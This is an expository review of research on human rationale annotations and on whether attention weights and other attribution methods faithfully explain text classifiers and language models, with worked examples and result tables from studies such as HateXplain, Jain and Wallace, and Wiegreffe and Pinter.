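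| Instruction | Film reviews: words marked | Film reviews: stop words | Common sense: words marked | Common sense: stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Words critical for predicting | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Parts that support | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Parts critical for predicting | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Examples with key words | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
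| Examples with long phrases | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The average agreement share of the words in a text equals the average fraction of words that annotators mark. For the same film reviews with the same labels, the average share was therefore 0.45 with the long examples and 0.21 with the removal instruction.

The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Changing "support" to "critical for predicting" lowered the fraction in one comparison and raised it in three. Chiang and Lee found no meaningful pattern among the vague instructions, and some of this variation may be chance. But the removal instruction produced the shortest rationales and the fewest stop words on both datasets.

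It also produced the most agreement on film reviews, whereas example annotations did not increase agreement. But more agreement does not make the shares a better measure of importance. An annotator who follows the removal instruction literally might leave "superb" unmarked because "wonderful" would still show that the review is positive, and leave "wonderful" unmarked because of "superb". Two words that are each enough to determine the label could then both have a share of 0.

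The choice of instruction can also change which explanation method seems most plausible. Chiang and Lee measured how well two methods that score words using gradients agreed with annotators' marks on film reviews. The simple gradient method had a kappa of 0.41 with the marks from the long examples and 0.42 with those from the removal instruction. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, agreed less than the simple method with the first set of marks (0.34) and more with the second (0.47).

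Herrewijnen and colleagues cite another 2022 study, by Sullivan and colleagues, as showing that instructions greatly affect the form and completeness of rationales. Herrewijnen and colleagues also found very little work that explicitly asks for every relevant word, so interchangeable words may often be marked by only a small share of annotators. Some instructions instead ask for the k most important words. The shares then always sum to k, so one word's share can rise only if another's falls.

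Researchers often leave out the details needed to judge such effects. Chiang and Lee reviewed the seven datasets in the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues. For three, they found information about the annotators but no detailed instructions, and for the other four, they found detailed instructions but no information about the annotators.

Careless work also lowers shares. Before screening their workers, Chiang and Lee recruited people with different approval rates, the percentage of their past tasks that requesters had accepted. Workers with rates above 80% marked nothing in about 17% of their annotations for the commonsense questions, although the researchers had warned that they would reject such work. For workers with rates above 95%, the figure was about 1.7%, but some of them still marked only the first word or seemingly random words.

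*HateXplain* also required annotators to have a 95% approval rate. Its pilot was mainly meant to find people who could classify posts accurately, and those people may not highlight carefully. If one of three annotators marks words at random, often only two of the three will mark even a decisive word.

### How far annotators agree

A common measure of agreement is Jaccard overlap (intersection over union), which is the number of tokens both people marked divided by the number that at least one of them marked. In *HateXplain*, the average overlap between pairs of annotators was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for random marks. The example sentence has an overlap of 0.51, so its level of disagreement is fairly typical of the dataset.

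The random baseline of 0.36 seems high. The researchers built it by picking five random tokens from each post for each imaginary annotator. In a post of 23 tokens, about the dataset's average, two such sets have an expected overlap of only 0.13. An overlap of 0.36 is closer to what we would expect for posts of ten tokens. Short posts would raise the average, but if the baseline is too high, the real annotators' agreement was further above chance than the comparison suggests.

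Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, and values of 0 and 1 mean the same as for Cohen's kappa:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the example sentence, two annotators' decisions about the same token differ 17.5% of the time. Two decisions drawn at random from all 40 would differ 38.5% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.175/0.385, or about 0.55.

Papers report different alphas for *HateXplain*, partly because some measure agreement on labels and others on rationales. The original figure of 0.46 appears in the description of how annotators labelled posts, so it evidently refers to labels. Muscato and colleagues give separate figures for labels and rationales, for both *HateXplain* and the Portuguese dataset HateBRXplain.

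| Dataset and source | Alpha for labels | Alpha for rationales | Overlap of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, original paper | 0.46 | – | 0.54 |
| HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| HateBRXplain, Muscato and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Muscato and colleagues label both overlaps HateBRXplain, but 0.35 is presumably the figure for *HateXplain*. They don't explain why it is so much lower than the original 0.54, but they may have used a different formula. For the immigration post discussed earlier, the average overlap between pairs of annotators is 0.61, but dividing the number of words all three marked by the number at least one marked gives 4/9, or 0.44.

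Agreement is higher in HateBRXplain, perhaps because its annotators were experts and chose between only two labels. In both datasets, agreement on rationales is well above chance, so the shares contain information about the texts. But the same alpha could arise if annotators agree on the key words and add others at random, or if two groups of annotators consistently rely on different evidence.

### What a small panel can show

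If 60% of all readers would mark a word and five annotators choose independently, the chance that exactly three mark it is 35%, and the chance that two or fewer do is 32%. When three of five annotators mark a word, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all readers who would mark it runs from about 0.15 to 0.95.

Rankings are unreliable too. Suppose that 80% of readers would mark one word and 60% would mark another. With three annotators, more will mark the first word 54% of the time, equal numbers will mark each word 30% of the time, and more will mark the second word 15% of the time. It would take about 40 annotators to reduce the standard error of the difference between the two shares to 0.1, half of the true difference.

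A larger panel would make the share more precise, but it still would not show why some people left the word out.

### Disagreement as information

In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, Sen, Samory and colleagues argue that researchers should not dismiss disagreement as noise, especially for subjective concepts such as sexism. In one of their examples, "women are terrible drivers", an annotator who marks "women" and "terrible drivers" has identified the stereotype, while one who marks only "terrible" has missed the generalisation about women. If all five annotators marked "terrible" and only two marked "women", "terrible" would get a weight of 1.0 and "women" only 0.4, even though the sentence is sexist because it generalises about women.

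Disagreement would also be informative if it followed differences in background. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected rationales from 744 people in six groups, combining two age bands (below 36 and above 37) with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). Annotators chose their own labels and marked the words that supported them. The researchers compared rationales only on texts where all six groups had chosen the same label, which left 209 of 480 customer reviews, 152 of 263 film reviews and 161 of 500 commonsense questions.

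On average, White annotators' rationales were the most similar to those of other groups. Young Black annotators' rationales were less similar to the others on both kinds of review, but not on the commonsense questions. Different people annotated each dataset, which makes it less likely that a few unusual annotators explain the result.

But each text had only one annotator from each group, so Jakobsen and colleagues couldn't compare two people from the same group on the same text. Such people might differ just as much as people from different groups. Differences in thoroughness could also contribute to the disagreement. Someone who marks {great} and someone who marks {acting, is, great} have a token F1 of only 0.5, although they agree about the strongest word.

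The researchers also compared the groups' marks with rationales from 16 language models. On reviews, the models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones, except that on film reviews they matched young White annotators better than older White annotators. With one gradient-based method, the best-matched and worst-matched groups differed by an average of 0.054 in token F1, and the average score was 0.29. Some gap between the highest and lowest of six scores would be likely by chance alone.

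Some of the disagreement probably has nothing to do with annotators' backgrounds. One question asked where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer was "bus depot". Jakobsen and colleagues note that someone could mark "people standing", "a line outside" or both. These phrases may be substitutes, like "superb" and "wonderful".

The two studies also reached opposite results on common sense. Jakobsen and colleagues found less agreement on commonsense questions than on reviews, and suggest that common sense varies between cultures. Chiang and Lee found more agreement on such questions than on film reviews, and suggest that people share common sense more than taste in films. But Chiang and Lee gave workers the correct answers and used only texts with clear answers, which may have reduced disagreement.

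If groups of annotators differ in which words they mark, the share of annotators who mark a word depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another would mark a word. The expected share is 50% if the panel has equal numbers from both groups, but 74% if nine in ten annotators come from the first group.

### Separating importance from division

Researchers could ask annotators to grade words as well as mark them. Everyone would first mark the text independently, then grade every word that anyone had marked. If annotators graded only the words they had marked themselves, the two who left out "acting" would not grade it. For the example sentence, the five annotators would each grade "but", "acting", "is" and "great", giving 20 grades in total.

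If the two people who left out "acting" then gave it a middling grade, the share of 0.6 would come from small differences in judgement near the cut-off for marking a word. Grades of zero would show that the annotators really disagreed about whether the word supports the label. High grades would suggest that the two had left it out because "great" was enough. Researchers would need to ask how strongly the word supports the label by itself, since annotators might otherwise give low grades to words with good substitutes.

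Averaging the grades can also hide disagreement. Muscato and colleagues asked five people of different backgrounds to rate how plausible a model's rationales were, from 1 to 5. For one post, the ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The average, 2.8, is near the middle of the scale, but only one person gave a 3. For another post, the raters nearly agreed: four gave a 4 and one gave a 3. These ratings were for whole rationales, but grades for single words could vary in the same way, so researchers should publish the individual grades.

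Annotators may also disagree because each person's choices vary from one occasion to the next, which repeating the task would test. Sen and colleagues ask whether the same person would give the same explanation twice. If every annotator has a 60% chance of marking "acting" each time, a person will repeat their decision only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 60% of people always mark it and the rest never do, everyone will repeat their decision. The average share is 0.6 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The second session would have to be late enough that people had forgotten their marks.

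To test for group differences, researchers need at least two people from each group to mark every text. They could then check whether people from different groups disagree more than people from the same group.

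## Do attention weights show what the model used?

Three papers from 2019 examined whether a word that gets most of a classifier's attention, such as "acting" with a weight of 60%, is the main reason for its answer. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks, which were common text classifiers at the time. One popular type, the BiLSTM, reads a text in both directions and carries information from word to word, so its representation of "acting" can contain information from every other word.

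### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They trained BiLSTMs with one attention layer to classify film reviews, tweets, news and hospital discharge summaries, and to perform question answering and sentence inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

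For each text, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. In the table, cells with two numbers give the average τ for each of the two classes the model can predict. The averaging model in the last column processes each word separately before taking the weighted average.

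| Task | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leaving words out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |
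| Questions about news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Most words in a long review hardly matter, but their ranking still affects τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that such noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and the effect of leaving words out. On average, those two measures correlated with each other by at least 0.2 more than attention correlated with either. Attention could still agree with them about the few most important words. Jain and Wallace also stressed that neither measure gives a word's true importance, so a low correlation shows that the methods differ but not which is right.

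Researchers tested whether different attention weights change a trained model's prediction by shuffling the weights 100 times while keeping the model's representations fixed. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. For one scathing film review, the model put much of its attention on "waste" and output 0.01, a confident "negative". Shuffling changed that output by a median of only 0.006.

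Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the model's output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when the weights fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the difference came close to this maximum. In the scathing review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and get the same prediction. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for it.

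Texts that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the attention weights often changed the prediction, and it was hard to find very different weights that produced the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in a discharge summary indicate the diagnosis, so the model has to attend to them.

### Erasing what the model attended to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights correctly rank the representations that enter the attention layer by importance to the output, regardless of what those representations contain. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and recomputed the output. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

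One group of models applied attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But on the Yahoo questions, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the predicted topic for only 9.2% of texts, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence. Neither removal changed the topic for 89.6% of texts.

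A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, so the model can still get the topic right after losing one of them. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in descending order of attention until the prediction changed. They then checked whether any of three other orders needed fewer removals: random order, order by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight, and order by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

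Removing items in order of attention often took fewer removals than a random order, but frequently took more than ordering them by gradients. Serrano and Smith trained 16 models with an encoder that mixes information between words or sentences. In every one, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Repetition in the text cannot explain this, because both orders were tested on the same texts.

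The encoder made a large difference. When a recurrent encoder read the whole text and the model attended directly to words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove most of the words before the prediction changed. It took fewer removals with encoders that mixed only neighbouring words, and fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally did at least as well as gradients. This matches the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found with their averaging model.

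### Could a trained model have produced those weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and chosen new ones for each text separately, so no trained model had produced the new weights. An average review in their data has 179 tokens, so they had 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, which makes it unsurprising that they found a solution.

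They also argued that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. Suppose a model represents "superb" and "wonderful" identically in "Superb acting, wonderful script". Moving attention weight from one word to the other would leave the prediction unchanged, but the original weights would still show which position contributed most to the average.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models with equal weights on every token. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 for baseball or hockey. They dropped the baseball or hockey task and one other news task, because attention cannot explain much in a model that does about as well without it. Jain and Wallace had found some of their lowest correlations on the baseball or hockey task.

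Next, they retrained the same model from eight random starting points. Attention stayed similar on film review sentences but varied a lot on texts classified as not showing diabetes. Finding very different alternative weights for those texts is therefore less surprising than it seems, but the variation also means that the weights partly reflect the random starting point.

To find out whether a trained model could produce misleading weights, they trained an "adversary" to copy an ordinary model's predictions while attending to different words. For predictions ŷ and attention weights α, with a for the adversary and b for the ordinary model, the loss on each text was:

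loss = TVD(ŷ(a), ŷ(b)) − λ KL(α(a)‖α(b))

With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the difference in predicted probability. A larger λ rewards the adversary more for changing its attention. The same parameters had to work for every text.

| Task | F1, ordinary model | F1, adversary | Divergence between their attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
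| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.41 |

With a larger λ, the divergence on full film reviews rose to 0.62, close to the maximum, and F1 was still 0.905. For diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.65. So Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models with misleading attention exist for some tasks, but found that Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated how easily attention can change. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such adversaries for question answering and sentence inference, but the adversaries did not learn different attention weights.

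Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights were higher for informative words. They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without context, and measured its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
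| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that normal training directs attention to informative words, but weaker evidence that the BiLSTM relied on those words. On full film reviews, the adversary scored 0.905, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The adversary must have obtained the information from positions that did not originally hold it, which is possible because a BiLSTM spreads information across the text.

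### When the representations are too similar

If two words have representations of 0.50 and 0.52, their attention-weighted average will be between 0.50 and 0.52 whatever the weights are, so shuffling the weights makes almost no difference. If the representations are 0.1 and 0.9, the average could be anywhere between those values. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, showed that LSTMs, the one-directional version of a BiLSTM, produce similar representations for different words, as in the first example.

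Conicity measures how similar the representations are by averaging the cosine similarity between each one and the mean of all of them. It is 1 if they all point in the same direction. For full film reviews, conicity was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions. The models also gave punctuation 28.6% of the attention weight in Yelp reviews, although it made up only 11.0% of the tokens.

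Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. The first subtracts the part of each new representation that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier ones. The second, the Diversity LSTM, adds a penalty for conicity to the training loss. On full film reviews, the penalty cut conicity to 0.08, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%. On the anaemia task, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.1%.

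They report that the Diversity LSTM's attention weights agreed better with gradients and that shuffling them changed its predictions more. People also preferred its attention as an explanation for 72.3% of Yelp reviews and 62.2% of sentence inference examples, though this is evidence that the explanations seemed plausible, not that they showed what the model used.

Representations can differ from each other without each one describing its own word. If "acting" and "great" swapped representations, conicity would stay the same, but the weights would point to the wrong words. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) therefore tied each representation to its word. Shuffling the attention weights then lowered performance on film review sentences by 18.0 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for an ordinary model. So how well attention weights show what a recurrent classifier used depends on how the network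 was built and trained.

### Large weights on small vectors

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTMs with one attention layer, whereas transformers have many. But transformers also mix information between positions, and their weights can mislead for another reason.

A transformer transforms each token's representation x into a vector f(x) before multiplying it by the attention weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of the resulting vector:

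contribution = ‖α f(x)‖ = α ‖f(x)‖

Suppose an attention head reads only "great" and a separator token, a marker that BERT adds at the end of a text.

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Its length | Weighted vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.48, 0.64) | 0.8 |
| great | 0.2 | (6, 8) | 10 | (1.20, 1.60) | 2.0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | | (1.68, 2.24) | 2.8 |

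The separator gets 80% of the attention but supplies only 29% of the output (0.8/2.8). A tenfold difference in length is large but possible, since lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the BERT head where they varied most.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT. Separators, commas and full stops had large attention weights but generally made small contributions. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the vector it multiplies was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. This supports an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when there is no useful information to collect from other tokens. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06, so large weights did not tend to go with short vectors.

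More frequent words also had shorter vectors, although their attention weights were no smaller on average. Raw weights therefore tend to overstate the contribution of common words such as "the".

Like raw attention, the corrected score does not show which label a word supports. If "drags" added (−1.20, −1.60) to the sum, its score would also be 2.0, but its vector would cancel the one added by "great". The score also covers only one attention layer, where the vector at "great" may already contain information from other words.

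### Attention compared with gradients and LIME

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention with other ways of scoring words in the same trained models. For five of their seven datasets, the model was BERT followed by a BiLSTM and one attention layer. For the other two, which had the longest texts, they replaced BERT with fixed word vectors. The comparison included LIME, which removes random sets of words from a text and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The table shows comprehensiveness, the fall in confidence after removing the top-scoring words, averaged over several cut-offs.

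| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial evidence | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Fact checking | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
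| Sentence inference | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Gradients beat attention on every dataset, and on several attention was hardly better than chance. But on sufficiency, which measures the fall in confidence when only the top-scoring words remain, attention did better than gradients on five of the seven datasets, though LIME was the best of the three on six. LIME has an advantage on both measures because it learns its scores by removing words, and the tests also remove words.

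Attention had the highest AUPRC against human marks on five datasets, which DeYoung and colleagues took as a sign that attention is plausible but not faithful. Two of those results look doubtful. On the clinical trial texts, attention scored 0.506, while the other methods scored between 0.014 and 0.016. If all the attention weights were nearly tied, a straight line between the two ends of the precision-recall curve would give an area of about (1 + 0.014)/2, or 0.507, even if the weights didn't match the human marks. The 0.525 score on yes-or-no questions fits the same pattern.

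The faithfulness measures also have weaknesses. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that raised one of attention's two scores from 0.13 to 0.61 on one dataset without changing performance on the task.

### Language models that generate text

Researchers have recently studied which parts of a prompt led a language model to a particular response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2, their method for learning how much each attention head should count, on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with one summarisation dataset and three question-answering datasets. They also tested it on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with about 7 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

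They used two measures. For the first, they removed the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences and recorded how far the log-probability of the response fell. With natural logarithms, a fall of 2.3 means the response became ten times less probable. For the second, they removed random sets of tokens or sentences, added up the scores of those that remained, and checked how well these totals predicted the ranking of the response's actual probabilities.

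AT2 consistently beat both gradients and a plain average over all attention heads. Running it takes less than half the time the model needs to process the text once.

Plain averaging did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. This fits earlier work that Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite, in which averaging was accurate for some language models and very inaccurate for others. The most useful heads were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across layers in the other two models, so a rule such as "use the last layer" is unlikely to suit every model. AT2's learned coefficients did transfer between tasks, since it performed similarly whether trained on the task in question or on a general dataset.

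They also used the scores to remove less important passages from the prompts of 4,000 questions that each required information from two passages. This improved the models' answers more than choosing passages by average attention did. The result is useful support for AT2 because AT2 learns to predict the effect of removing text, not the quality of the answers.

Adding up scores works poorly when words can replace each other. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.9 if the prompt contains "superb", "wonderful" or both, and 0.2 if it contains neither. The best-fitting additive scores are 0.35 for each word. They correctly predict that removing both words lowers the probability by 0.7, but they also predict that removing just one lowers it by 0.35, when it would actually stay the same.

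A token can also influence a response indirectly, by affecting earlier generated text that the final answer relies on. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces these indirect effects. On two datasets, its graphs beat direct scores in all 40 comparisons across five attribution methods, by an average of 11%. Attention from the answer directly to the prompt would miss indirect effects, just as direct scores do.

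Other recent work combines attention with gradients. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes one such method for models that generate text. It also warns that a method can score better on faithfulness simply because the test leaves more of the input in place, so a fair comparison must retain the same amount of information for each method.

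*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input and if the model's training prepared it for such changes. Without that training, a model may react to the gaps left by removed text, so scores that predict its reaction accurately, as AT2's do, could still be a poor guide to how it used the complete text.

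## Do attention and human marks match, and does training them to match help?

A classifier trained only on labels gets no information about which words people would mark, so its attention may or may not favour them. AUROC is a convenient measure of the match. It is the chance that a marked token has a higher weight than an unmarked one. In the example sentence, if people marked {acting, great}, the imaginary model's weights would rank the marked word higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.92. The exception is "great" (0.12) against "drags" (0.20). Random weights would average 0.5.

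### Attention without training on marks

Real classifiers usually do much worse. *BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the attention from BERT's classification token in the last layer, averaged over heads. On the full film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated, AUROC was 0.48 when BERT was trained on the labels of 100 reviews and 0.64 when it was trained on 1,472. So training on labels alone can move attention towards the words that people mark.

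On SST, a dataset of film review excerpts that average 22 tokens, the same measure rose from 0.36 to only 0.49 with all 6,541 training examples. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found an AUROC of 0.36 on SST for another transformer, BigBird-RoBERTa, so its last-layer attention tended to rank marked words below unmarked ones. The SST marks come from a rule applied to people's sentiment labels for every phrase in each excerpt, rather than from words people highlighted, and they cover almost half the tokens.

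The result also depends on how researchers extract the weights. For the same BigBird-RoBERTa models, attention rollout had an AUROC of 0.28, while ALTI, which also accounts for the vectors that the attention weights multiply, had 0.59.

Other researchers have compared attention with where people look as they read. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?*, a 2022 study of sentiment classification, compared the four words that received the most attention in a sentence with the four that readers looked at most. About 50% of the words matched in one eye-tracking dataset and about 40% in another. Both figures were higher than those for random weights. In a 20-word sentence, two random sets of four words would overlap by 20% on average.

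*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) used eye-tracking data from 23 people who read film plots and answered questions about them. For two older kinds of network, greater similarity to human attention went with better performance. XLNet, a transformer, performed best but did not show this pattern. Eye movements are only indirect evidence about marks, because a reader has to look at "The plot drags" to understand the example sentence but would not mark it as a reason for a positive label.

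### How attention training works

Researchers can push a model's attention towards human marks by adding a second term to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × attention loss

The attention loss measures the distance between the model's attention weights and the reference attention, which researchers build from the marks. The number λ sets how much this distance counts.

Two common distances are mean squared error and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The table shows both for the example sentence. The target is each word's agreement share divided by the total.

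| Token | Target | Model's attention | Squared difference | Term in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.144 | 0.714 |
| acting | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.090 | −0.208 |
| but | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.230 |
| is | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.230 |
| drags | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
| The, plot, the (together) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Loss | | | 0.037 (mean of 8) | 0.966 (sum) |

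The two distances penalise different mistakes. KL divergence depends on ratios, so "but" and "is", which have a tenth of their target weights, account for almost half of it but only about 6% of the squared error. The weight of 0.20 on "drags" adds to the squared error directly but affects the KL divergence only by leaving less weight for the other words.

The same λ can also have very different effects depending on the attention loss. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.80, the classification loss is −ln 0.80, or 0.22. With λ = 1, the attention loss is then 14% of the total for squared error and 81% for KL divergence. The gap is much wider for long texts, where every weight is tiny. On full film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues found that an untrained BERT had an average squared error of 0.0000008 and a KL divergence of 0.084. They therefore rescaled each attention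 loss to start at the same size as the classification loss before tuning λ.

### Evidence that training improves plausibility

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked people which explanations they preferred. They trained two networks on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues annotated. Both networks weight each sentence and classify the review from the weighted sum. One learned its weights from the labels alone, while the other, Zhang and colleagues' network, learned them from the human marks.

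Crowd workers saw two copies of a review and its label. Each copy highlighted the three sentences that a different network had weighted most heavily. Workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label, or said they were equal. The test covered the 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, and at least two workers had to agree on each answer.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
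|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on marks against trained on labels only | 43% | 20% | 36% |
| Trained on labels only against random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |

Training on human marks produced more convincing highlights, although attention trained only on labels was much better than chance. Strout and colleagues noticed that the network trained only on labels was more likely to choose sentences about the plot, which are weak evidence of the reviewer's opinion. Accuracy was also slightly higher with marks (90.0% compared with 88.5%), a difference of three reviews out of 200.

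The workers judged whether the sentences supported the label, so their preferences are evidence only of plausibility. Strout and colleagues found that when both networks misclassified a review, the one trained on human marks tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other highlighted more that supported the right one. They had too few of these reviews to draw a firm conclusion. If the pattern is real, the better highlights from the network trained on marks would make its errors harder for a reader to notice.

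#### Hate speech

*HateXplain* trained a recurrent network and BERT with and without reference attention, using a λ of 100. Its attention loss was cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence only by an amount that depends on the target, so it trains the model the same way. The table shows its results and those of Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), a later method from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. All the explanations are attention weights.

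| Model | Accuracy | Token F1 | IOU F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, labels only | 0.621 | 0.369 | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent network, *HateXplain* training | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.222 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, *HateXplain* training | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
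| BERT, SRA | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

After training with a loss meant to bring attention closer to human marks, the recurrent network's attention matched them much better, but BERT's matched them worse. The researchers had chosen the settings that gave the best classification rather than the best match. They also report that a larger λ improved plausibility, which makes BERT's result harder to explain.

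Both models became slightly more accurate and less biased. To measure bias, the researchers checked how well each model separated hateful or offensive posts from normal ones when all the posts mentioned the same community. They combined the results for ten communities into one score, which rose from 0.653 to 0.691 for the recurrent network and from 0.762 to 0.807 for BERT. They think it helps that annotators' rationales often contain the names of communities.

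SRA trains one of BERT's 144 attention heads. It compares that head's weights directly with binary marks, so every marked word has a target of 1. Because the head's weights sum to 1, they come closest to these targets when they are divided equally among the marked words. SRA also applies the attention loss only to hateful and offensive posts, whereas *HateXplain* training pulls attention towards equal weights in normal posts. This may be one reason why SRA matched the marks better.

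SRA's IOU F1 is more than four times that of BERT trained only on labels, and its token F1 is much higher, but its AUPRC is slightly lower (0.753 against 0.778). AUPRC is the only one of the three measures that uses the order of all the weights, so SRA's weights are no better than ordinary attention at ranking words.

The number of words picked may explain part of the difference. *HateXplain* counts the five words with the highest weights as the model's rationale. SRA's precision was 0.937 and its recall 0.579, which suggests it picked only about six words for every ten that people marked. A model that picks fewer words can avoid many wrong ones without ranking words any better.

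The effect on bias was mixed. SRA scored 0.714 on the measure described above, below the 0.762 of BERT trained only on labels. But it was better at distinguishing hateful or offensive posts that mention a community from normal posts that do not (0.835 against 0.757).

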